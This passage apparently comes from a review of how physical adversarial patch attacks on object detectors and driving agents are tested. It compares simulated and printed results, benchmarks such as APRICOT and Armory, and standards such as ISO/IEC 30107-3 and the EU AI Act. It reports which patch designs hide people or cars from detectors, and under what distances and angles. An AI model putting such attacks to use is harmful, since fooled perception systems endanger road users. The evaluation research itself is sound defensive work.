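| Distance | Angle off centre | Printed patch | AdvScene | Flat overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6 | 58.6 | 50.0 |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.2 | 31.7 | 57.7 |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2 | 0.0 | 59.9 |
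| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.7 | 63.7 | 44.5 |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 49.0 | 53.4 | 47.2 |
| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | 66.9 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7 | 42.2 | 13.9 |
| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.2 | 34.8 | 8.3 |
| All photographs | | 45.3 | 46.0 | 51.7 |

The overall success rate for the flat overlay is only 6.5 points too high because its errors happen to cancel out in the average. Within one metre, its success rate rises from 50% to 60% as the camera moves to the side, while the printed patch's falls from 63% to almost zero. Across the eight combinations of distance and angle, the rank correlation with the printed patch is 0.07 for the overlay and 0.86 for AdvScene.

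If all eight combinations counted equally, regardless of how many photographs each had, the averages would be 39.3% for the printed patch, 43.2% for AdvScene and 42.1% for the overlay. The overlay would look more accurate than AdvScene, even though it gets the effect of angle badly wrong. Similar averages are therefore poor evidence that a controlled test works.

Beyond three metres, AdvScene's rates are about 15 to 17 points too high. Yuan and Zhang attribute this to the small size of the target in the image and to errors in the 3D model and camera position. They sensibly base their later conclusions on shorter distances, where the model had matched the photographs well.

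Yuan and Zhang describe AdvScene as 99.3% consistent with the physical results, but this number is just 100% minus the difference between the two overall success rates. Two tests could both have a 45% success rate even if different images fooled the classifier in each. Since the researchers have matched pairs of images, they could report how often both images in a pair had the same outcome. The check covers one classifier and one patch per scene, so it provides little evidence about whether AdvScene would rank several attacks correctly.

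### Patches on cars and around them

When people use a test to choose between attacks, a reversed ranking is a bigger problem than misjudging how well each attack works. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report such a reversal for patches that hide cars from an overhead camera. Against a YOLOv3 detector retrained on aerial images, they compared a printed sheet on the car's roof, about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, with three long strips on the ground around the car. In digital tests, they also tried strips on only two sides.

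They optimized the patches digitally to lower the detector's objectness score. On digital images of a side street, the three strips lowered the score by an average of 86%, the roof sheet by 73% and the two strips by 67%. Random patterns in the same places lowered it by 21%, 29% and 16%, respectively.

The physical evaluation uses 5,225 video frames of the side street, filmed from about 40 metres up, and 2,126 drone frames of a car park, filmed from about 60 metres. These results come from an earlier experiment in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which Woo and Lee cite in the heading of their table. The scores and frame counts are the same in both papers, so the two papers should count as one physical experiment, presumably with the patches printed for the 2021 study.

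The 2021 study included its own digital test, so readers can check the reversal without mixing patches from different papers. The table shows how much each design lowered the objectness score. The printed results are for parked cars in the sun on the side street, the only conditions in which Du and colleagues tested both designs.

| Test | Roof sheet | Three strips around the car |
|---|---|---|
| Digital, Woo and Lee | 73% | 86% |
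| Digital, Du and colleagues | 71% | 81% |
| Printed, grey car | 75% | 57% |
| Printed, white car | 72% | 25% |

The ranking from the digital tests reversed outdoors. The roof sheet remained about as effective, while the strips lost much of their effect. Woo and Lee suggest that the roof sheet stays aligned with the car, whereas the strips depend on exact placement and on the surrounding scene. This is plausible, but the evidence for the reversal comes from two cars in one street, and Du and colleagues did not print a random pattern for comparison.

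The choice of score also affects the conclusion. Woo and Lee's digital patches lowered the detector's mAP from 56.2 to 6.0 with the roof sheet and to 7.5 with the three strips, so by that measure the roof sheet was already slightly better before printing. A study that tests whether a ranking holds when conditions change should check it with more than one score.

The effect of location also reversed between the digital and outdoor tests. In the digital tests by Du and colleagues, the roof sheet lowered the score by 88% in the car park and 71% on the side street. Outdoors, with both cars parked in the sun, it lowered the grey car's score by 49% in the car park and 75% on the side street, and the white car's score by 25% and 72%.

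The results for the digital random patterns suggest this. These patterns lowered the score by 51% in the car park and 29% on the side street, so the optimized sheet's advantage over them was 37 points in the car park and 42 on the side street. Subtracting the control puts the two locations in the right order but does not correct the ranking of the roof sheet and the strips. The two locations also had separately optimized patches and different camera heights.

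Woo and Lee conclude that simulating rain, fog and other weather during optimization does not improve the patches. Their objectness scores support this conclusion, but their mAP scores contradict it for all three designs. Du and colleagues printed only patches made without simulated weather, so the physical results can't show whether simulating it helps.

### The arguments for and against strict control

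Strict control lets researchers identify the cause of a difference in results. If one patch succeeds in 60% of photographs on a cloudy day and another in 40% on a sunny day, the weather may be the reason. Bagley and colleagues used a screen because, they argue, the usual success rates from video frames don't permit a fair comparison. Lian and colleagues used simulation for a similar reason.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) accept that argument in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They studied printed decals for vehicle roofs, using a simulation with exact camera positions as their main test and physical photographs as a rough check on it.

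The argument against strict control is that a narrow test favours attacks tuned to it. In the same study, Shrestha and colleagues optimized a separate decal for each of 24 simulated images to make a segmentation model miss the vehicle. All 24 attacks succeeded, even with printable colours. A single printable decal designed to work on every vehicle succeeded in 42% of the same images. The tailored decals did not have to survive simulated printing or random transformations, so the researchers treat their success rate as an upper bound, not as what a realistic attack would achieve.

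Attackers can tune a patch to a viewpoint in the same way. Yuan and Zhang optimized patches from one camera position and found that, without EoT, they almost never worked from other positions. ALLUDE's car texture worked perfectly for a fixed camera but lost most of its effect when the camera moved. Simplified targets can also give misleading results, as Bagley and colleagues found when people turned or moved sideways, unlike the stationary cardboard figures.

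These arguments are compatible because a controlled test can include many conditions. Testers can compare two patches fairly under the same thousand combinations of distance, angle and light. The conditions used for scoring should differ from those used to design the patch. Otherwise, a high score may only mean that the attacker fitted the patch to the test.

Researchers can easily vary a thousand conditions in a simulator, but the images may be unrealistic. Photographing a thousand matched physical setups avoids this problem but is expensive. Most practical remedies therefore combine a large controlled test with a small physical one.

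### Sampling conditions from a published range

One remedy is to publish the range of conditions that a test is meant to cover, then draw the test conditions from that range at random once the attacks are final. Attackers may know the range but not the exact conditions. The tester uses the same conditions for every attack.

Researchers have tried parts of this in simulation. ALLUDE's designers sampled 100 of 5,400 configurations, but they optimized a new texture for each one. Yuan and Zhang varied nine camera settings, such as distance and tilt, one at a time, and rendered 2,457 views per scene. The physical protocols of Eykholt et al. and D'Urso et al. use fixed lists of positions instead.

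The range of test conditions has to be wide enough to include some in which the attack fails. In the simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, the decal succeeded against their main segmentation model in 29% of cases when the camera looked almost straight down, and never when it was more than 60° from vertical. With the camera nearly overhead, the success rate fell from 69% at heights of 19 to 30 metres to 4% at 50 to 63 metres. Depending on the heights tested, the same decal could have looked highly dangerous or harmless.

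Publishing the result for each condition lets readers calculate a level for their own use:

ASR = Σ w_c · ASR_c

ASR_c is the success rate in condition c, and w_c is the share of time the reader's camera spends in that condition. The shares must add up to 1. A drone operator who always flies at 55 metres could ignore the results from 20 metres. The formula works only for conditions the test covered, and each one needs enough images for a reliable rate.

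### Reference patches and controls

Laboratories could also test the same reference patches alongside their own. If a reference patch succeeded in 50% of trials in one laboratory and 30% in another, readers would know that the setups differ and that the two laboratories' other results should not be compared directly.

AdvPatch is the closest thing to a common reference for hiding people, since several groups have tested it. But Feng and colleagues printed it, while Bagley and colleagues showed it on a screen, and neither paper describes sharing identical physical copies. Sharing prints would help more than sharing an image file, because printers reproduce colours differently.

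A change in conditions can affect some attacks more than others, as it did with the roof sheets and ground strips. Dividing every score by a reference patch's score therefore can't convert one laboratory's results into another's. Several reference patches, both weak and strong, would be better than one, and they would need replacing when new detectors resist them all.

Researchers have tried controls more often than shared references. Shrestha and colleagues compared each adversarial decal with an ordinary design of the same size. The adversarial decals had success rates of only 3% to 7% against four object detectors, and the researchers attribute between half and nine tenths of this to the mere presence of an object on the roof. For their main segmentation model, the ordinary design had almost no effect at any height or angle. This is good evidence that the effect that weakened with distance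 came from the adversarial pattern.

### A small real test set

The most direct remedy is to repeat part of the controlled test with printed attacks. Several groups have done this, but they checked different things. Hingun and colleagues checked the position and colours of rendered patches but not the resulting detections, while Yuan and Zhang compared success rates. Zheng and colleagues compared defences and found that PAD was weak against printed patches.

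A small test may also be inconclusive. Shrestha and colleagues printed their decal, put it on two toy vehicles and took 24 pairs of photographs with and without it. They detected no effect, but the data were compatible with any success rate up to 13.3%. The simulated rate was 12.1%, so the photographs could neither confirm it nor rule it out, and the researchers acknowledge that the test was too small.

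A laboratory can calculate how many trials it needs. Measuring a success rate of about 12% to within 6 percentage points takes roughly 110 independent trials. A laboratory needs about 350 trials of each attack to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one that succeeds 40% of the time from one that succeeds 30% of the time. If the rates are 60% and 30%, it needs only about 40 of each. Photographing both attacks from the same positions can reduce the number of trials needed for these comparisons.

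A useful real-world test set would therefore include a few attacks of clearly different strength, plus a random pattern. The tester would photograph each one from the same positions, reproduce those positions in the controlled test, and compare how well each attack works, how the attacks rank and how each condition affects the results. If the two tests agree only at short distances, the conclusions should cover only those distances, as Yuan and Zhang's do.

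If a simulator fails this check, adapting the model to the simulator may help. In *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, light retraining on simulated data raised REALM's average rank correlation with the real trials from 0.70 to 0.88. Too much retraining could hide how well a model copes with unfamiliar conditions. The higher correlation gives some support to researchers who retrain detectors on CARLA images before attacking them, but they would have to confirm the benefit with photographs of printed attacks.

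The check should also include several models, since a ranking of attacks may hold for only one of them. Shrestha and colleagues compared a decal limited to colours measured from their printer with one that used a generic set of colours. The printer-based decal was stronger against three of six standard segmentation models, but the generic one was stronger against two of the four object detectors. Testing more models takes little extra work once the photographs exist, because researchers can run the same images through each one.

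## How widely the shared tests are used

A fair and realistic test makes results comparable only if several groups run it. Adoption is hard to measure because the easiest figures to find, citations and repository statistics, include people who noticed a benchmark but didn't use it.

### Citing a benchmark and running it

APRICOT's citation count includes papers that never ran a detector on its photographs as well as papers that ran full experiments on them. Zheng and colleagues, for example, cite APRICOT and GAP (25 types of patch, 9,266 images) as two popular patch datasets, mainly to argue that both are inadequate.

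To confirm that a paper used a benchmark, a reader has to check that the paper's images, attacks, thresholds and scoring formula match the benchmark's. If they do, the reader can compare the paper's results directly with those published for the benchmark.

Some projects reuse only part of a shared test. *Embodied Active Defense* took one billboard scene from CARLA-GeAR and changed the objects in it. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, pasted the ten patches from ImageNet-Patch into images they chose themselves. Armory's Dynamic APRICOT kept APRICOT's goal of making a detector report a false object at the patch, but replaced the printed patches with green panels that software fills during the test. Reusing part of a test saves work, but the new scores can't be compared with those from the original.

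*Segment and Complete* changed less, adding new outlines to APRICOT but leaving the photographs as they were. It then used the dataset to measure how much its defence reduced targeted success. Other teams can still compare their results with these if they use the same detector and thresholds.

APRICOT therefore has a clear record of reuse by other teams, helped by its age and its file format. Braunegg and colleagues made the annotations compatible with the standard software for COCO, so a team that already tests on COCO needs little new code.

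Citation counts are harder to interpret. The journal version of PADetBench by Lian and colleagues appeared in November 2025 and had one citation in the Scopus database by June 2026. Seven months is too short for many groups to run a benchmark and publish the results, and the count may not include citations of the 2024 preprint.

By contrast, *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) had 78 Scopus citations by April 2026. It has been out much longer, and it presents a new attack as well as the benchmark. Researchers may cite it for the attack, so its citation count does not show how many groups ran its tests.

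### Ten attack and defence papers from 2025 and 2026

Reading individual papers gives better evidence than counting citations. The table below covers ten papers found in searches on physical attacks and how researchers test them, excluding papers whose main purpose is to present a benchmark. This is a convenience sample, and papers with unusual physical tests were more likely to come up, so it can't be used to estimate how common any practice is in the field.

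Eight of the papers appeared in earlier sections, and Kumar and Agarwal's is described above. The tenth, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), proposes a patch optimized against two detectors at once.

| Paper | Subject | Main tests | Shared material used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Attack on detectors | Public photographs, their own CARLA scenes and their own printed patches | Photographs without attacks |
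| Kumar and Agarwal | Software that finds patches | New image sets with patches and noise | Ten patches from ImageNet-Patch |
| Bagley and colleagues | Attack on person detectors | Public photographs, cardboard figures and real people | Photographs without attacks |
| D'Urso and colleagues | Attack on sign detectors | A stop sign and a small research vehicle | None |
| Woo and Lee | Attack on aerial detectors | Digital aerial images | Physical results from Du and colleagues |
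| Shrestha and colleagues | Attack on aerial models | Their own simulation and 24 pairs of photographs | Standard models |
| Wong and colleagues | Attack on driving agents | Their own patch positions in a CARLA town | Public agents and the CARLA Leaderboard's records |
| Sun and colleagues | Attack on driving agents | Simulated routes with a screen on another car | Public agents |
| Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues | Attack on a driving agent | Simulated pedestrians in patterned shirts | A public agent |
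| Lu and colleagues | Defence against misleading text | Photographs of handwritten words and a second benchmark | SCAM |

Only Lu and colleagues' main tests include a shared set of photographed attacks. None of the main tests in the table is APRICOT, REAP, CARLA-GeAR, PADetBench or APDE. Most of the groups did share something, usually the target of the attack or the background images.

Some of the papers had a good reason not to use a shared test. APRICOT can't test a new attack, so eight of the ten papers couldn't use it. Nobody offers a ready-made test for a screen on the back of a moving car or a patch split between two pedestrians.

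Zhu and colleagues put patches on the backs and sides of trucks in CARLA. They had less need to build their own test, because CARLA-GeAR already has a truck scenario with matched controls. For their CARLA and printed tests, they show example images without success rates. They report "high attack success rates" in the physical world but give no number to compare with other attacks.

The digital part of the study is much better, as it includes grey, white and random-noise patches as controls. These leave the detectors' average mAP on COCO between 50 and 56, while the new attack lowers it to 28 and the older AdvPatch attack to 32. Zhu and colleagues write that their attack consistently outperforms earlier ones, but AdvPatch did slightly better against YOLOv5 on another photo collection, PASCAL VOC, where it lowered mAP to 18.6 and the new attack lowered it to 19.2.

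Kumar and Agarwal created their own data to combine patches with image noise. They used 2,000 photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 from COCO as clean examples. They added each of the ten patches to photographs from both collections to make 40,000 attacked images, then applied three kinds of noise to the test images to make another 52,800 images.

Although the paper calls these patches physical, the researchers added them digitally. In a separate test on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the classifier ResNet-50 correctly classified 82.7% of clean images, 60.9% of images with a patch, and 12.5% of images with both a patch and the most harmful kind of noise. The comparison does not include noise alone, so it is unclear how much of the extra drop in accuracy depends on the patch. No existing patch benchmark combined patches with noise, so building a new test set was reasonable, but it adds to the scores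 that other groups cannot compare with their own.

### The photographs that researchers already share

Zheng and colleagues found that most work on attacking and defending detectors uses photographs from COCO or INRIA-Person, a pedestrian dataset. But each team adds patches to the photographs in its own way, so researchers don't share a common set of physical attacks.

Using the same background photographs does not by itself make results comparable. AdvPatch reduced the average detection score to 32.1 in the COCO test by Zhu and colleagues and to 33.9 in APDE, by Zheng and colleagues. These scores are similar but measure different things, so they don't amount to a replication. Zhu and colleagues averaged over all COCO classes and tested a patch made for YOLOv5 on three detectors. Zheng and colleagues scored only the detection of people and used patches made for the detectors under attack.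 The overlap thresholds also differed, at 0.45 and 0.5 respectively.

APDE fits these habits well because it uses both photo collections and stores every image at 416 by 416 pixels, a size common in earlier papers. A team that already tests on INRIA-Person could switch to it with little effort. CARLA-GeAR takes more work to use. Nesti and colleagues supply ready-made patches for only two 2D detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, so someone with a newer YOLO model has to make new patches with a separate tool and generate the images. CARLA-GeAR's licence also forbids commercial use, which may put off companies.

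New papers often describe themselves as the first of their kind, which makes existing tests easier to overlook. *Multi-Scenario Simulation of Machine Learning Based Vision Attacks in CARLA* (2025) describes itself as the first comprehensive evaluation of attacks on camera sensors in dynamic environments. Three years earlier, Shen and colleagues had tested stop-sign attacks on a moving car in 45 simulated settings. Kumar and Agarwal write that the lack of a benchmark patch dataset is holding back defences, but they name two such datasets and take their patches from one of them.

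### Armory after the GARD programme

Members of a government programme were expected to use Armory, which is true of few of these benchmarks. Its later history shows how much a shared test can depend on its funding.

The original code repository, Two Six Labs' *armory-testbed*, now carries a notice that only participants in DARPA's GARD programme should use it. The notice gives this version the new name GARD-Armory and refers everyone else to armory-library, a reworked version that is easier to combine with other software. Outsiders can still legally run the old code under its open-source licence, but any bugs they find are unlikely to be fixed.

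As of about 2025, the old repository on the code-sharing site GitHub had 183 stars (user bookmarks) and 66 forks (copies that people can modify). It had received no code changes in the previous year. Three contributors had made more than half of the project's 2,030 changes. The main package had about 230 downloads a month, a number that can include automatic installations. None of these figures measures use of the successor, armory-library.

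The change also affects anyone who wants to compare a new defence with Armory's published results on green panels. Those results came from the old version, which ran tests inside containers (packages that bundle a program with the other software it needs). A laboratory that uses armory-library should first reproduce one of the old results for an undefended detector. If the score differs, the laboratory can't attribute a later improvement to its defence.

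### Two reviews from 2026

Recent reviews still criticise the lack of a common test. In *SoK: Security and Privacy of Foundation-Model-Powered Robots*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 96 papers on robots controlled by large general-purpose AI models. They found that researchers commonly use their own testbeds or adapt existing tasks, so the reported strength of an attack or defence depends heavily on the test. The scores differed so much that the reviewers often had to use qualitative labels instead of numbers in their comparison tables.

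Gong and colleagues want one framework that can generate attacks, evaluate defences and assess privacy, and the papers they reviewed include attacks through voice commands, poisoned models and network connections. No patch benchmark tries to cover all of that, so the lack of such a framework does not mean that benchmarks such as REAP have failed. But Gong and colleagues' complaint about inconsistent tests closely matches the one Hingun and colleagues made about road signs in 2022.

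In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) proposed a common test for attacks on detectors, limited to digital attacks without patches. They found that even papers on these attacks used different images, scores and limits on how much the attacker could change.

Winter and colleagues explain that detectors are harder to benchmark than classifiers because attacks on them can succeed in more ways. An attack on a classifier either changes the answer or fails, while an attack on a detector can hide an object, mislabel it, move its box or create a false object. They therefore score errors in location and class separately, and add two measures of how much the attack alters the image. A physical benchmark would also have to specify the patch's size and position, the camera and the lighting.

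### Why a digital leaderboard was easier to adopt

RobustBench (2020), a leaderboard for digital attacks on image classifiers, has attracted more interest than Armory, which is about the same age. The RobustBench repository had 735 stars and 100 forks at the end of August 2025, though stars measure attention more than use.

A user can install RobustBench with one command and download a collection of trained models with it. The test itself is also simple. In its best-known version, the attacker may change each colour value in an image by at most 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The main score is

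robust accuracy = (images classified correctly under every attack tried) / (all test images)

The standard evaluation runs AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that the user does not have to tune. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 clean images correctly but AutoAttack makes it mislabel 35 of those 90, its robust accuracy is 55%. A stronger attack could only lower this score, so the leaderboard gives an upper limit on robustness.

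Two laboratories that test the same model this way use the same images and the same limit on the attacker, so they should get almost the same result. Physical attacks have no equivalent of the 8-step limit. A rule such as "at most 10 inches wide" would still leave open the distance, the material and the part of the object that the patch covers. Printing also adds a cost that a digital test avoids, and Hingun and colleagues describe real-world evaluation as exceptionally costly.

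Attack and defence researchers also have different incentives. A defence that does well on a public leaderboard gets a rank that others can see. Researchers who propose a new patch attack often want to show that it works in a situation nobody has tried, which they can't do with a standard scene.

A drawback of RobustBench's simplicity is that its main rankings exclude defences that respond randomly. The canary defence by Feng and colleagues, which resisted adaptive patches by making random choices, would not qualify. If a benchmark for physical attacks adopted the same rule, it could discourage such defences.

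### The standard for fake faces and fingerprints

Biometric systems, which recognize people by their faces, fingerprints or other features, have a formal standard for tests with physical fakes. ISO/IEC 30107-3, published in 2017 and revised in 2023, covers the testing and reporting of "presentation attacks". In such an attack, somebody tries to interfere with the system by presenting its sensor with an object such as a printed photograph, a video on a screen, a silicone mask or a gelatine fingerprint.

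Some attackers want the system to recognize them as another person, while others want to avoid recognition. The definition covers a person who wears adversarial glasses to fool a face-recognition system, but not a patch on a stop sign.

The standard groups the fakes into species. A species contains all the fakes made by the same method, even if they imitate different people, so paper photographs of 50 faces could be one species and silicone masks another. Testers calculate an error rate for each species:

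APCER_s = (attacks of species s that the system accepts as genuine) / (all attacks of species s)

APCER stands for attack presentation classification error rate. A second rate measures how often the system is wrong about honest users:

BPCER = (genuine presentations that the system rejects as attacks) / (all genuine presentations)

BPCER is the bona fide presentation classification error rate. Testers need both, because a system that rejected everyone would have a perfect APCER.

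When testers summarize attacks of similar difficulty, they report the species with the highest error rate instead of an average across species. For example, if a system wrongly accepts 2 of 200 photographs, 6 of 200 screens and 24 of 80 masks, its combined error rate is 6.7%, but its error rate for masks is 30%, and an attacker who knows this will use a mask. The worst-case scores in APDE serve the same purpose.

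The standard also separates tests of the component that detects fakes from tests of the whole system. A mask might get past that component but still fail because it does not look enough like the account's owner. Testers of the whole system therefore report how often it accepts an impostor. They also count the cases in which the system gives no response, so that these are not left out of the results. The distinction between component and system tests is similar to the difference between hiding a stop sign from a detector and making a car drive past it.

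Under ISO/IEC 30107-3, a test report has to describe the species of fake and give the numbers of fakes and test subjects. The standard does not supply a fixed kit of masks or set a maximum error rate, although certification programmes, such as the FIDO Alliance's programme for biometric login systems, add requirements of that kind. Following the standard makes two laboratories' reports easier to compare, but the laboratories may still have tested with masks of different quality.

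Researchers who test patches could adopt much of this without waiting for their own standard. They could treat patches made by the same method and printed on the same material as one species, then report results for the most successful species separately. By that definition, APRICOT's 60 patches are arguably a single species.

The test conditions would be harder to copy. A person usually stands close to a face scanner or puts a finger on a sensor, so the distance and angle vary little, but a car's camera records a sign from many distances and in any weather. A standard for road signs would have to specify these conditions or require testers to report results for each.

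### What broader AI standards require

Documents that apply to AI more generally give much less detail about physical tests. ISO/IEC 24029 is a series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, from 2021, is a technical report, so it gives information but sets no requirements. It surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods, including field trials, but has no procedure for making a patch and placing it in front of a camera.

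Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a network's output stays acceptable for every input in a defined range. The standard does not define the range of images that a printed patch could produce at different distances and in different light, so anyone applying these methods to a patch would have to define it first.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a new edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* in 2025. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and includes physical examples such as altered road signs. Researchers can use it to describe an attack consistently, but it doesn't explain how to test one.

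Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their providers must also take measures against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake. The article does not specify patches, distances, numbers of trials or acceptable success rates, but it instructs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

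The article also does not apply directly to ordinary road vehicles, which many of the shared tests cover. The Act leaves their requirements to separate vehicle-approval laws, and EU lawmakers must adapt those laws to take the Act's rules for high-risk systems into account. Article 15 is more directly relevant to other high-risk systems, such as some that identify people from a distance.

The European standards organizations CEN and CENELEC have been drafting detailed standards to support Article 15, with separate work on robustness and cybersecurity. If the EU formally recognizes such a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A physical test in one of these standards could therefore spread much faster than a research benchmark. Providers should check whether the current texts require tests with real objects and cameras, because digital attacks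 alone could meet a requirement to test "adversarial examples".
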